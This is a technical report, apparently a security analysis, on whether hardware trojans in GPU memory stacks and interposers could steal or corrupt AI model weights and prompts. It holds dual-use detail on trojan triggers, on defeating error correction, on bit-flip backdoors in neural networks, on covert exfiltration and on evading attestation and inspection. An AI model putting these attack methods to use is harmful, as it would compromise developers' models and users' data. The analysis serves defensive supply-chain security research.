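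From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and sold governments rigged machines for decades. The *Washington Post* and European broadcasters exposed this in 2020. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from 2010 that describes agents intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing implants and sending the equipment on to the buyers. In September 2024, thousands of pagers used by Hezbollah members exploded in Lebanon. Israel had arranged for the pagers to be made with explosives inside, and its prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation.

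The evidence is much weaker in the cases that involve chips. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had put tiny spy chips on server motherboards from Supermicro, which now sells Blackwell servers. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their denials. Bloomberg stood by the story, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. The allegation is poor evidence that the threat is real, though *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security for brain implants and similar devices, cites it to show that the threat "is not theoretical" while noting that it is formally contested.

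*Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) presents two other cases as fact. One is a "kill switch" in a commercial microprocessor that supposedly blinded Syrian radar during an Israeli air raid in 2007. That story rests on unnamed sources, and no government has confirmed it. The other is a backdoor that researchers found in 2012 in the ProASIC3, a reprogrammable chip with military uses. They extracted a secret key that opened an undocumented interface. The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied building in any way around its customers' security and said it disabled its internal test facility before shipping. The interface seems more likely to have been a leftover test feature than a deliberate backdoor. This case is the most relevant precedent for HBM because HBM stacks also have factory test ports, and a feature built for testing can do the same damage as a trojan.

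The lack of a known HBM trojan is only modest reassurance. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. A trojan in a memory stack would also be very hard to find by accident.

### Whether anyone would do it

Memory companies have a lot of profit to lose. In February 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast an annual operating profit of 179.4 trillion won for SK hynix, well over $100 billion. A proven trojan, or a credible rumour of one, would put much of that at risk. No plausible buyer of stolen weights could pay enough to justify that risk, so the company's management is very unlikely to plant a trojan.

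A scheme by a few employees is easier to imagine but harder to carry out. Design teams use software to check that the layout matches the circuit design, so a change to only one would raise an error. The plotters would need people with access to both, and the extra block would have to pass reviews without anyone asking what it was for. South Korean prosecutors have repeatedly charged former Samsung and SK hynix staff with passing technology to Chinese companies, so insiders can evidently be recruited, but copying files is much simpler than altering a product that dozens of colleagues will examine.

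A trojan in SK hynix's masks would also be poorly targeted. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that NVIDIA would ship about 2.4 million Rubin GPUs in 2026, which at eight stacks each is around 19 million stacks. SK hynix's two-thirds share would be nearly 13 million. The trojan would be in every one of those, including any that reached firms like TechInsights, whose business is taking chips apart. Tampering with only a few packages during assembly would leave less evidence, but the attacker would have to know which GPUs were going to the target.

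Most thieves have cheaper options than a trojan in HBM, which takes years to reach a datacenter and must then still get the data out. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including bribery, exploiting unpatched software and taking extra copies from less secure machines. It also mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The DDRop board costs even less.

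The opposing case depends almost entirely on states. A government can press a supplier in ways that a criminal can't, and the Crypto AG affair shows that a government will take over a company when it has enough to gain. NVIDIA's HBM comes from two companies in South Korea and one in the United States, and its advanced packaging is concentrated in Taiwan. An intelligence agency that infiltrated SK hynix would reach most of the world's Rubin GPUs. The more ambitious threat model in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes built-in controls for AI chips, includes states that take part in chip design and manufacture.

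Attackers' potential gains are also growing. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their main concern is the theft of models that can automate AI research. A base-die trojan would probably cost the attacker a small part of that sum, because the memory company would pay for the masks and the factory. According to RAND, a state with existing infrastructure also pays far less for each new operation than it would cost to build the capability from scratch.

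A trojan in HBM is too unlikely to influence a hospital's or bank's choice of GPU, but it is a real possibility for an AI developer whose weights a major power badly wants. Software flaws and bribed employees are still much more likely threats. A trojan would become a greater concern as developers closed these easier routes, and a state that expected them to do so would have to start work on one years ahead.

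### What security frameworks ask of hardware suppliers

RAND's report grades protection for model weights from SL1 to SL5, where SL5 means that a system could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. SL3 includes security-minded hardware sourcing, and SL4 includes confidential computing. SL5 includes strong limits on hardware providers, such as using only parts that the developer made itself or got from "an extremely reliable source". No AI developer makes its own HBM, so meeting that limit depends on whether SK hynix, Samsung and Micron are reliable enough. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues expect that keeping research secrets from the most capable states could take compartmentalized supply chains and years of preparation.

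Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacture can bypass every other security mechanism, and they ask chip providers to use anti-tamper technology from design onwards. They want security terms in contracts to extend to suppliers four and five steps removed, which would include the memory companies. They also want critical parts physically inspected, for example with X-rays, and tamper protection wherever data is in plaintext, which on a B300 includes the HBM.

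Their acceptance test would not detect a trojan in an HBM stack, though, because it checks only functions of the compute die. The buyer tests a sample of GPUs to confirm that memory isolation keeps the host out, attestation produces valid proofs and the firmware rejects unsigned code.

Thiergart and colleagues also ask for several suppliers of each critical part where feasible, and NVIDIA already has several for HBM. Having several suppliers protects well against shortages and limits how much of a fleet one bad supplier could affect. The benefit for secrecy is less clear, because a spy agency can then target three companies instead of one, and compromising any of them exposes the data in that company's stacks.

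## What a trojan in an HBM stack or interposer could do

No researcher has publicly demonstrated a trojan in an HBM stack, in silicon or in simulation. The closest published attack on HBM needs no malicious hardware. In *On the Thermal Vulnerability of 3D-Stacked High-Bandwidth Memory Architectures*, Elahi and Badawy (2025) expect that one program could slow another by heating the memory banks around the second program's data.

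Any estimate of what a saboteur in a memory company or packaging plant could achieve therefore has to draw on research into ordinary DRAM, stacks of logic dies, and packages that combine dies from several companies. The 2026 review *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* calls the weaknesses of multi-vendor packages that run AI workloads a "critical and unaddressed security gap".

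### Four places for a trojan

An HBM stack only responds to read and write commands from the memory controller on the compute die, so it can't start a transfer, contact another stack or send anything over PCIe. After a read command, it has to put the data on the wires a fixed number of clock cycles later.

This rules out many of the attacks that researchers have described for multi-die packages. In *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems* (2022), a trojan in one die overwrites another die's memory by sending false messages in the cache coherence protocol, which processors use to keep their copies of shared data consistent. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021) describes malicious dies that spy on these messages or impersonate other dies. All of these attacks need a malicious die that takes part in the protocol, and a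 conventional HBM stack does not. NVIDIA's planned NVHBM weakens this limit because it moves the memory controller into the base die.

A trojan in a DRAM die can access only the commands and data for that die's own cells. In the B300's twelve-high stacks, that is 3 GB, about 1% of the GPU's 288 GB of memory. DRAM processes make slow, bulky logic, and cell arrays fill most of the die, so complicated processing is unrealistic. Simple operations on whole rows, such as copying one row into another or letting a row's charge leak away, are much easier. The trojan would also have plenty of storage, because manufacturers build in spare rows to replace faulty ones.

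**Base die.** The base die handles all of its stack's traffic and already contains logic a saboteur could use. Semiconductor Engineering's *Are You Ready For HBM4?* lists a test engine from the DRAM vendor and direct-access ports, and describes a repair feature that replaces a faulty data wire. (It also lists a controller, but on Hopper and Blackwell the controller is on the compute die.) A test engine writes patterns into memory and checks what comes back, so a saboteur might only need to modify it. The article also recommends adding a programmable test engine, which would make a modification even easier to disguise.

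A base-die trojan is limited mainly by time, because anything it does to outgoing data has to fit within the fixed response time. Flipping a bit would fit easily, since it takes a small fraction of a nanosecond, but a long calculation would not. The trojan could still copy data and process it later. Power is hardly a limit, because a stack draws tens of watts and a small circuit would use milliwatts at most.

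**Passive interposer.** A passive interposer carries the traffic of every stack, but it contains only wiring, so it can't compute, store data or wait for a trigger. *ToSHI* (Vashistha, Rahman et al.), a study of security in multi-die packages, warns that a dishonest interposer factory could change the wiring or vias to cause early failures or leak signals. For example, an extra wire could bring a memory signal to the underside of the package, where someone with a probe could record it. The wire would carry one of a B200's 8,192 data signals, and its electrical load might disturb that signal enough to cause errors.

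**Active interposer or added die.** An active interposer contains transistors as well as wires. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) proposes using one as a defence. A trusted factory would build in monitors that check each memory request and block forbidden ones. The interposer's logic takes up 2.68% of the available area, and checking coherence messages slows programs by about 4% on average.

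If a malicious factory built the monitors in that position, they could read, block or change the traffic between the compute die and all of its HBM stacks, which is more than passes through any single stack. But the design does not transfer easily to a GPU. Williams and colleagues expect factories to use older processes, such as 65 nanometres, and their figures come from a 64-core processor with far less memory traffic. On a B200, the added transistors would have to relay thousands of wires at nearly 8 gigabits per second each without disrupting the timing.

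A malicious assembler could also hide an extra die in the package. *Comprehensive Analysis on Hardware Trojans in 3D ICs* (Zhang, Dofe et al., 2020) describes earlier work on a trojan die between the layers of a stack, where it could store the secrets that pass through. The added delay would be hard to distinguish from normal variation between chips. In an HBM stack, though, the die would have to line up with thousands of vias and fit under the same cooler.

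| Location | Data within reach | Logic and storage | Room and power | Possible triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM die | About 1% of a B300's memory | Simple row operations, large storage | Small gaps between cell arrays, microwatts | Repeated row openings, stored data, heat |
| Base die | One stack, or an eighth of a B300's memory | Full logic, with storage in the DRAM above | Ample space, milliwatts | Commands, addresses, data, elapsed time, heat, test ports |
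| Passive interposer | Wires of all stacks, but no means of recording | None | Changes to wiring only | None, though wires can wear out |
| Active interposer or added die | Up to all stacks | Full logic and storage | Ample space, but strict timing and height limits | Same as base die |

A malicious die could also monitor neighbouring dies without accessing their data. Vashistha and colleagues write that a die inside the package can measure the heat, power use and electromagnetic signals of the dies beside it with far more sensitivity than outside equipment can. In principle, a base die could monitor the compute die's encryption engines this way, although nobody has shown this on a GPU.

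### One stack's view of a model

A GPU spreads its data across all its stacks so that it can read from all of them at once. This technique, address interleaving, divides memory into small chunks and assigns neighbouring chunks to different stacks and channels. A channel is a group of data wires that receives its own commands. HBM4, the type in Rubin, has 32 independent channels per stack (Siemens, 2026).

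NVIDIA does not publish exactly how its GPUs spread data across HBM stacks, but suppose they do it in 256-byte chunks. In a weight matrix with 8,192 two-byte weights per row, each row takes up 16,384 bytes, or 64 chunks. A GPU with eight stacks puts about eight of those chunks in each stack, so one stack holds about an eighth of every row of every matrix, in runs of 128 weights.

One malicious stack is therefore a poor way to steal a model, because the model can't run on a random eighth of its weights. Jain and colleagues argue that raw copies of GPU memory are enough to rebuild a model, because serving software keeps weights in large, regular blocks, but that applies to a copy of the whole memory. If all eight stacks came from the same sabotaged design, they could capture everything between them, but they have no connection to one another, so an attacker would have to collect each share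 separately and combine them.

Interleaving protects text less well. If the software stores each token as a four-byte number, a 256-byte chunk holds 64 consecutive tokens, about 50 English words. A 10 kB record of 2,500 tokens would fill about 39 chunks, so each stack would receive around five readable passages.

Interleaving does not protect against tampering at all. Each stack holds part of every layer, so one malicious stack can damage the whole model.

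### What researchers have built

Hardware trojans have worked in real chips. *Silicon Demonstration Of Hardware Trojan Design And Detection In Wireless Cryptographic Ics* describes two trojans on 40 chips that encrypt data and transmit it by radio, which TSMC made with an old 0.35-micrometre process. The trojans leaked the encryption key through tiny changes in the radio signal. Production tests could not detect them because the signal stayed within the range that manufacturers allow for normal variation. *ATTRITION* (2022), a paper on evading trojan detectors, cites another trojan in fabricated chips, triggered by a capacitor, that gave a program unauthorized privileges.

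*TrappeD* (Nagarajan, De and colleagues, 2020), the most detailed work on DRAM, simulates trojans that a factory adds by altering a chip's layout. The trigger is also a capacitor, which gains a little charge each time a program accesses one particular address. After about 1,837 accesses in quick succession, it activates the payload. One payload connects two DRAM rows just as the chip rewrites a row it has read, so the data goes into both rows and the attacker can read the second copy.

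In simulations by Nagarajan and colleagues, the trigger takes up 43 square micrometres, about half a millionth of a typical memory chip, and draws 0.6 microwatts while idle. They conclude that optical inspection and power measurements would miss something so small, but they did not test this. They also give two different figures for how few accesses could activate the trigger in the worst case, 68 and 1,502.

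They then emulated a complete attack on a small processor. A program accessed the trigger address 1,837 times, then read a secret number from an address it was not allowed to read. The emulation replaced the capacitor with a counter in the processor's cache, so it tested the logic of the attack but not the circuit.

This design would not carry over directly to HBM. A GPU's caches are on the compute die, which a memory company does not make. An HBM version would have to count openings of a DRAM row, and many repeated reads never reach memory because the caches serve them. Rows also open less frequently than the accesses Nagarajan and colleagues simulated, which were 11 nanoseconds apart. The Rowhammer tests of Olgun and colleagues opened HBM2 rows about 45 nanoseconds apart.

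Zhang and colleagues tested trojans that span several layers of a stack, in simulations of a 45-nanometre process and on FPGA boards. In one experiment, capacitors in a layer near an encryption unit charged according to the secret key, changing the unit's power use by less than 2.5%. An attacker who made 6,000 power measurements on an FPGA version recovered all 16 bytes of the key with the trojan and 14 without it, so the trojan helped only modestly.

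Their detection result is more relevant to HBM. They tested a method that looks for trojans by comparing a chip's supply current across repeated runs of the same operation. It found a trojan in all five versions of an ordinary flat circuit but in only one of five stacked versions, because stacked dies have noisier power supplies. The test circuits were small and contained no DRAM, so the exact detection rate means little for HBM, but the extra noise should still make this kind of test harder.

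*Detecting denial-of-service hardware Trojans in DRAM-based memory systems* (Salem and Topham, 2022) simulates trojans that slow memory down by adding delays of 1.25 to 11.25 nanoseconds inside a DDR3 memory controller. Across about two million accesses, three of the five trojans never caused a delay longer than the longest seen without a trojan, and the other two did so twice each. The paper proposes a detector that learns the normal spread of delays for each type of access and looks for shifts.

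The most relevant interposer study is *Lurking in the Shadows* (2025), which examines CoWoS, the TSMC packaging technology that NVIDIA uses. It proposes narrowing a short stretch of a power wire so that the current gradually destroys it. This raises the segment's resistance by about 10% but barely affects the supply voltage, because many parallel wires share the current. The change can go undetected in simulated X-ray images.

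| Work | Trojan's location | Setting | Overhead | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Silicon Demonstration* | Wireless encryption chip | 40 fabricated chips | Within normal variation | Production tests missed it |
| Nagarajan and colleagues | Processor cache and DRAM | Circuit simulation, processor emulation | 43 µm² for the trigger | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stack of logic dies | 45 nm simulation, FPGA boards | Under 2.5% power change for the key-leaking design | Current test found 5 of 5 flat and 1 of 5 stacked |
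| Salem and Topham | DDR3 memory controller | Simulation | 1.25–11.25 ns per delayed step | Worst-case delay reveals little, delay patterns may reveal more |
| *Lurking in the Shadows* | Interposer power wiring | Simulation | 10% more resistance in one wire segment | Simulated X-rays can miss it |

In these studies, only the wireless chips were real hardware, and the only study to use a GPU-style package concerns power wires rather than data. There is good evidence that someone could build a small trojan that could pass ordinary tests, but much weaker evidence that it could do anything useful to an attacker with the enormous flow of data through an HBM stack.

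### How an attacker could trigger it

A confidential VM has its GPUs to itself, so an attacker would struggle to activate a trigger like the one in *TrappeD*, which needs a program to access one address repeatedly to charge a capacitor. Ordinary AI work would probably not activate it by accident either. A language model reads each weight about once per token, so accesses to the same address are usually milliseconds apart, and the capacitor would lose its charge in between.

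A trigger that responds to particular data would be easier to set off. Anyone who can send a prompt to an AI service can put data of their choice into its HBM, where the base die can read it. The attacker could therefore be an ordinary remote user.

The pattern has to be long enough that it doesn't come up by chance. Each B200 stack handles about 1 terabyte per second, or 125 billion eight-byte values. If the data were random, one specific eight-byte value would appear about once every

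2⁶⁴ ÷ (1.25 × 10¹¹ per second) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁸ seconds,

which is 4.7 years. That seems rare, but across the roughly 13 million stacks that SK hynix might supply for a year's Rubin GPUs, it would happen somewhere every 11 seconds. A 16-byte pattern would take about 10²⁰ years to appear in one stack. Real data is not random, so these figures are only rough, but they show why factory testing is so unlikely to activate a well-chosen trigger. A circuit that recognizes 16 bytes needs perhaps a few thousand transistors.

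In *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (2021), Hu, Zhao and colleagues built a more flexible trigger into an AI accelerator's memory controller. The trigger identifies input images in the memory traffic by the accelerator's access pattern, then checks them for a geometric feature. It worked even when the images were noisy or software had preprocessed them, and the attacker did not need to know anything about the model. Much of the same traffic passes through an HBM base die, but only for its own stack, so interleaving would make a pattern that spreads over a whole image harder to recognize.

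Heat and elapsed time are cruder triggers. Zhang and colleagues emulated a heat-activated trojan that took nearly 7 minutes to trigger in conditions like those in a stack, and more than 11 minutes with better cooling. A trojan that counts clock cycles needs no outside signal, but its designer would have to choose the delay years in advance and could not target a particular customer.

### Altering data

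The effect of changing a single bit depends on how the GPU stores numbers. Many language models use BF16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. With an exponent field E and a fraction field F, the size of the number is

2^(E − 127) × (1 + F ÷ 128).

A weight of 0.01 has E = 120 and F = 36, which gives 2⁻⁷ × 1.28 ≈ 0.01. In binary, 120 is 01111000. Flipping the top bit gives 11111000, or 248, and the weight becomes

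2¹²¹ × 1.28 ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁶.

The largest BF16 number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so multiplying this weight by anything much over 100 overflows to infinity. The error then spreads through every later layer of the model. The exponent flip in *GPUHammer* did the same kind of damage on a real GPU.

This kind of tampering is easy but obvious. The model starts producing nonsense, and the operator reloads it or replaces the GPU. Changes that leave the model working most of the time are harder to make. *TBT* (2019) showed that a few carefully chosen bit flips can plant a backdoor in a neural network, so that it works normally until its input contains a certain pattern. *Deep-TROJ* (Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gets a similar result by corrupting the tables that record where data is in memory, so that the computer fetches the wrong blocks of weights.

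Both attacks rely on Rowhammer-style faults, which are hard to aim. A malicious stack could make the same changes precisely, and only as the data leaves, so the stored copy stays correct. But the attacker still has to work out which bits to change in a particular model. A designer who sabotages a base die years before the GPU is in service cannot know which model it will hold or where the software will put each weight. A precise backdoor would therefore need a trojan that can receive new instructions after delivery, which would make it larger and harder to hide.

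### Why error correction does not help

GPUs protect HBM with error correction in two places, one of which is inside the stack. TechInsights' *Samsung HBM3 from AMD Instinct MI300X Memory Floorplan Analysis* reports that Samsung's HBM3 can correct 16-bit errors internally, while the on-die correction in HBM2E handled only single-bit errors. The memory company designs the correction circuit, so the circuit offers no protection against that company.

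The other is on the compute die. The controller calculates check bits for each block of data and stores them alongside it in HBM. When it reads the block back, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones.

A simple version uses one check bit, chosen to make the total number of ones even. The data 1011 has three ones, so its check bit is 1. If a fault changes the data to 1010, the total is odd and the controller detects an error. If something also changes the check bit to 0, the total is even again and the altered data passes the check.

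Real codes use more check bits but have the same weakness. For the codes that memory normally uses, the check bits c of any data d satisfy

c(d ⊕ e) = c(d) ⊕ c(e),

where ⊕ is exclusive-or and e marks the bits that change. A trojan that wants to change the bits in e only has to flip the fixed set of check bits c(e) as well, whatever the data is. With a typical code that corrects single-bit errors and detects double-bit errors, this means flipping at least four bits in total. Random faults very rarely flip exactly the right four, but a circuit built for the purpose would do it every time.

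Keeping the error-correcting code secret would not help much, because every write sends the stack a block of data along with its correct check bits. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that altered check bits would defeat error correction in DRAM. They suggest storing the check bits in a separate memory thoroughly vetted for trojans, but HBM keeps them in the same stack as the data. Error correction is meant to catch faults, and it uses no secret key that would stop a malicious part from producing valid check bits.

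### Old data, ignored writes and wrong addresses

A malicious stack could save a block of data and return it later in place of a newer one. The old block would still have valid check bits, so error correction would accept it. Replaying old blocks has no effect on weights that never change, but GPUs constantly overwrite other data, such as intermediate results and the KV cache. Replaying that data could mix part of an earlier conversation into a new one.

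A stack could also ignore writes, leaving the old data in place. DRAM doesn't confirm writes, so the controller proceeds as if they had succeeded. DDRop shows how damaging dropped writes can be even when the data is encrypted. In HBM, the old data would be plaintext.

The firmware's wipe between customers protects the first customer's data only if the memory carries out the writes. A malicious HBM stack could ignore them and return zeros to anyone who checked, then return the first customer's data when the next customer sent a trigger. The data would survive a reset if the stack kept its power, but not a shutdown.

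Trojans that redirect memory accesses may be an even greater risk. Hopkins, Shield and North (2016) studied them in *Redirecting DRAM memory pages*, and Salem and Topham say they could bypass memory protection. The GPU's firewalls check addresses on the compute die and let the host read memory outside the protected region, but circuits in the stack determine which cells an address reaches. A malicious stack could therefore return data from the protected region in response to a permitted host read, and the firewall would let the data through because the address was allowed.

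Battering RAM uses a similar technique on DDR4. Nobody has tried it on HBM, where it would need a malicious stack and a malicious host working together.

### Failing on cue

A trojan needs almost no logic to disable a GPU, since it only has to corrupt data until the software crashes. NVIDIA's threat model excludes denial of service, but a supplier's trojan is a broader threat than an owner cutting the power, because it could disable GPUs in many datacenters at once, against their owners' wishes.

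Slowing a GPU down quietly is harder. The delays Salem and Topham simulated would not work in an HBM3E stack, because the controller reads data at a fixed time and would get garbage if the data came late. A stack could still cause repeated errors that the GPU has to correct, or report a false high temperature so that the GPU slows itself down. With NVHBM, delays like the simulated ones would become possible.

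An attacker can't use a signal to trigger the weakened power wire in *Lurking in the Shadows*. The wire is meant to fail within about 100,000 seconds (roughly 28 hours) of use, after which the worst voltage drop grows by about 19%. A GPU that broke so soon might well fail in burn-in or in the server maker's tests before it reached a customer. The method also takes about an hour of work per package, so it suits a few chosen targets better than a whole fleet.

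### Getting stolen data out

A trojan's easiest attack is to read data, because the GPU sends plaintext to the stack. Getting that data to an attacker is difficult. The trojan chips that TSMC made in 0.35-micrometre silicon had their own radio transmitters, but an HBM stack has neither a transmitter nor a network link.

A trojan without a link would need a covert channel, meaning a way to send data through something that isn't designed to carry it, such as small changes in heat or power use. Suppose it managed 1 kilobit per second. A 70 GB model is 560 billion bits, so leaking it would take

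560,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 560 million seconds ≈ 17.7 years.

A 10 kB prompt is 80,000 bits and would take 80 seconds.

The result depends heavily on the channel's speed, which is an assumption because nobody has measured a covert channel out of HBM. At 100 kilobits per second, leaking the model would take about 65 days. Channels that use heat are usually much slower than 1 kilobit per second, and any physical channel needs a receiver close to the server. A channel this slow could realistically leak selected prompts but not a whole model. The trojan would still have to find the interesting prompts and piece them together from the fragments in its own stack.

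At about 1 kilobit per second, a trojan would take about a quarter of a second to leak each 256-bit key that protects PCIe traffic. A dishonest host that had recorded the encrypted traffic could then use the right keys to decrypt the model weights in it. Even a slow channel could therefore expose a whole model if the GPU's firmware ever keeps these keys in HBM. NVIDIA's 2025 white paper and release notes don't specify whether it does.

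Otherwise, a trojan needs help from something else with a fast connection to steal a model in bulk. The 2023 survey *Security of Electrical, Optical and Wireless On-Chip Interconnects* describes several trojans that copy data from a chip's internal network and pass it to a malicious program on the same chip. In one of these attacks, the program selects which traffic the trojan copies, and the attacker switches the trojan off afterwards.

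An accomplice like that makes little sense in a confidential GPU, because the program would have to run in the customer's own VM, where it could read the weights without any trojan. A trojan is useful only to an accomplice outside the VM, such as the host's operator, who could get data through the unprotected part of GPU memory, or the next customer to use the GPU, who could get it through the failed wipe. Either could copy data far faster than a covert channel would allow. Even at 100 megabytes per second, copying a 70 GB model would take less than 12 minutes.

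Both routes would need the trojan in all eight stacks to get the full model. The route through the next customer also requires the GPU to be reassigned, so it would not work against a developer who keeps the same GPUs for years. The route through the operator would still work against that developer, but the operator and the supplier would have to be working for the same attacker. That realistically limits the attack to states and makes it harder to keep secret.

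Tampering is simpler than stealing data because the trojan doesn't have to send anything out. One malicious stack could ruin a model's output without an accomplice, a covert channel or any knowledge of the model, and error correction would not stop it. A state could slow down a rival's AI work with a trigger and a few gates, and the damage might look like the ordinary memory faults for which large datacenters already replace GPUs.

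## What testing, inspection and attestation can detect

A trojan in an HBM stack would matter much less if someone could detect it before a customer's data reached the GPU. Memory companies, assemblers and NVIDIA all test the parts before they reach the datacenter, and the customer's software attests the GPU before using it. These checks would have to detect three kinds of change: a stack or interposer swapped or altered during assembly, a base die that a foundry altered without the memory company's knowledge, and a trojan that the memory company put into its own design.

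### What NVIDIA's attestation measures

Attestation is the only one of these checks that the customer runs. On an H100, according to Gu and colleagues, only one small security processor can read the private key fused into the compute die. When the GPU boots, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs the attestation report. The verifier then follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so a compromised driver can't supply a false one.

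The attestation report has room for 64 measurements, each a hash of one component or a group of related settings. The verifier compares them with NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware version, and any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. NVIDIA says the measurements cover the fixed hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the hardware after boot, some settings that change while the GPU runs, and the microcode that the driver loads. Hashing every register and all memory would be impractical, so NVIDIA's engineers picked the registers they considered most important. Outsiders can't easily check that choice, because the reference files identify measurements by number and don't explain them.

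NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results a verifier can return. Version 3.0 has 31 for each GPU, covering certificates, signatures, version numbers, the hardware model and whether debugging is on. None refers to the memory dies or the interposer.

Attestation covers less than customers might expect. In a developer forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel driver. According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of its fuses, its stored firmware and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not of the driver itself. The CPU's attestation can cover the driver, because it can include the software in the confidential VM. Neither the CPU's attestation nor the GPU's covers HBM.

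Attestation would not detect a trojan in a base die shipped by a memory company. When the GPU boots, the compute die hashes its own firmware and registers and signs the result with its key. Those measurements would all be correct, so the check would pass. One of the hashes might include something about the HBM, such as its capacity or model number, but the compute die would have to get that information from the stack, and a stack with a trojan can report the same values as one without. The compute die can measure firmware because it can read every byte of it, but it has no way to read the transistors in the base die.

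### The repaired memory channels

The best public evidence of what attestation detects about memory comes from a compatibility problem with repaired Hopper GPUs. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA can permanently disable a faulty HBM3 channel by programming fuses, so the customer does not have to return the GPU. The repaired GPU works normally, but its measurements change. Drivers older than r550.127.05 did not recognize the new values, so repaired GPUs failed attestation. In its advisory, NVIDIA lists five affected driver versions, tells customers to upgrade, and says the failures are not a security vulnerability.

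Attestation reflects some of the memory's configuration, so a crude swap, such as a stack with the wrong number of working channels, might well show up as a mismatch.

Still, the advisory describes no check on whether the memory dies are genuine or unmodified. Since the GPU measures its fuses, the hash most likely changed because NVIDIA had programmed a fuse, presumably on the compute die. A trojan built into a stack at the factory would not change the compute die's fuses. Even if the firmware queries each stack for its working channels, a malicious stack would report that they all work.

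Measuring hardware closely also means that attestation has to allow for every legitimate variation. Newer drivers, for example, accept measurements from repaired GPUs that older drivers rejected. GPUs with stacks from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron all have to pass too, so attestation can't require one particular kind of memory.

### Factory tests

Memory companies put HBM through unusually thorough testing because nobody can replace a stack after assembly. Electronic Design's *When AI Meets HBM* says that one defective stack can ruin a module on a board costing tens of thousands of dollars, so manufacturers test every layer, often several times. A "known good die" is one that has passed these tests. Micron ships its HBM2E as a "known good stacked die", which an assembly company then joins to the customer's chip.

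A stack with a dormant trojan can receive that label too. The memory company also writes and runs the tests, so if its engineers planted the trojan, they would know which patterns to avoid as triggers.

Testing gets harder after assembly. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Practical Approach To DFT For Large SoCs And AI Architectures* explains that many of a die's pins then connect permanently to other dies, where a tester can't reach them, so engineers have to test some dies through others. For one chip with HBM, Synopsys describes a final test in which circuits on the main chip exercise the memory. If a fault needs deeper analysis, the HBM vendor does it through the stack's direct-access port, so the company that made a suspicious stack is also the one best able to examine it.

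The standard IEEE 1500 test port gives other companies a narrower view. According to Cadence, the port's uses in HBM include testing and repairing the solder connections and identifying channels. In HBM3 the port can also return a device ID, which helps catch the wrong part. But a copy of the part can return the same ID, and so can a genuine part with a trojan inside.

Thummala, Winton and colleagues at Cornell make a similar point about chips in general in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026). Buyers can run functional tests on every part, but these offer "negligible protection" against a change that preserves normal behaviour. X-raying a chip or taking it apart gives much stronger evidence but, according to the paper, takes days to weeks per device, so buyers do this only on small samples.

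### X-rays and electron microscopes

X-ray imaging can show the inside of a finished package without destroying it. In *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026) scanned an NVIDIA P100, an older GPU that TSMC packaged with the same family of technology as the H100. They could not make out the fine wiring in the interposer at a resolution of 0.7 micrometres. They recommend that features be two to three times larger than the resolution, or roughly 1.4 to 2.1 micrometres for this scan. Their simulation of a production-line scanner had a resolution of only about 7 micrometres.

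An extra die should still be visible in such a scan, since it would be millimetres wide. A rerouted wire in the interposer probably would not be visible, and the transistors of a base-die trojan are far too small to see. Better equipment helps only to a limited extent. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) puts the resolution of commercial X-ray tools at 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre and reports that chipmakers have no great option for fast, in-house, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres.

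Much sharper X-ray images exist. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) cites an experiment that imaged 22-nanometre chips at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres without damaging them. This kind of imaging generally needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building. It also produces a huge amount of data. If the circuits and wiring of a 100-square-millimetre base die are 10 micrometres deep, an image at that resolution has about

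(10⁻⁴ m² × 10⁻⁵ m) ÷ (1.46 × 10⁻⁸ m)³ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ points,

or 300 trillion, for one die of one stack.

Electron microscopes can image individual circuits, but the analyst has to grind or etch the chip away first. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the best-known test, a 2023 study of four chips made at 28, 40, 65 and 90 nanometres. The researchers had the chips' design files. They made 40 small changes to the files, but not to the chips, and used software to compare the files with thousands of microscope images. The software found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small standard circuits that make up a chip's logic. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip.

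In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with improved software and found every change. But some cells with different functions look the same in these images, so even better software can't tell them apart. The 28-nanometre library has five such pairs, mostly a cell and its logical opposite. Swapping two cells in the layout of a small 28-nanometre processor was enough to give every program full privileges, though they did not manufacture the chip. They advise designers of sensitive chips to avoid the look-alike cells, and doing so would add very little area.

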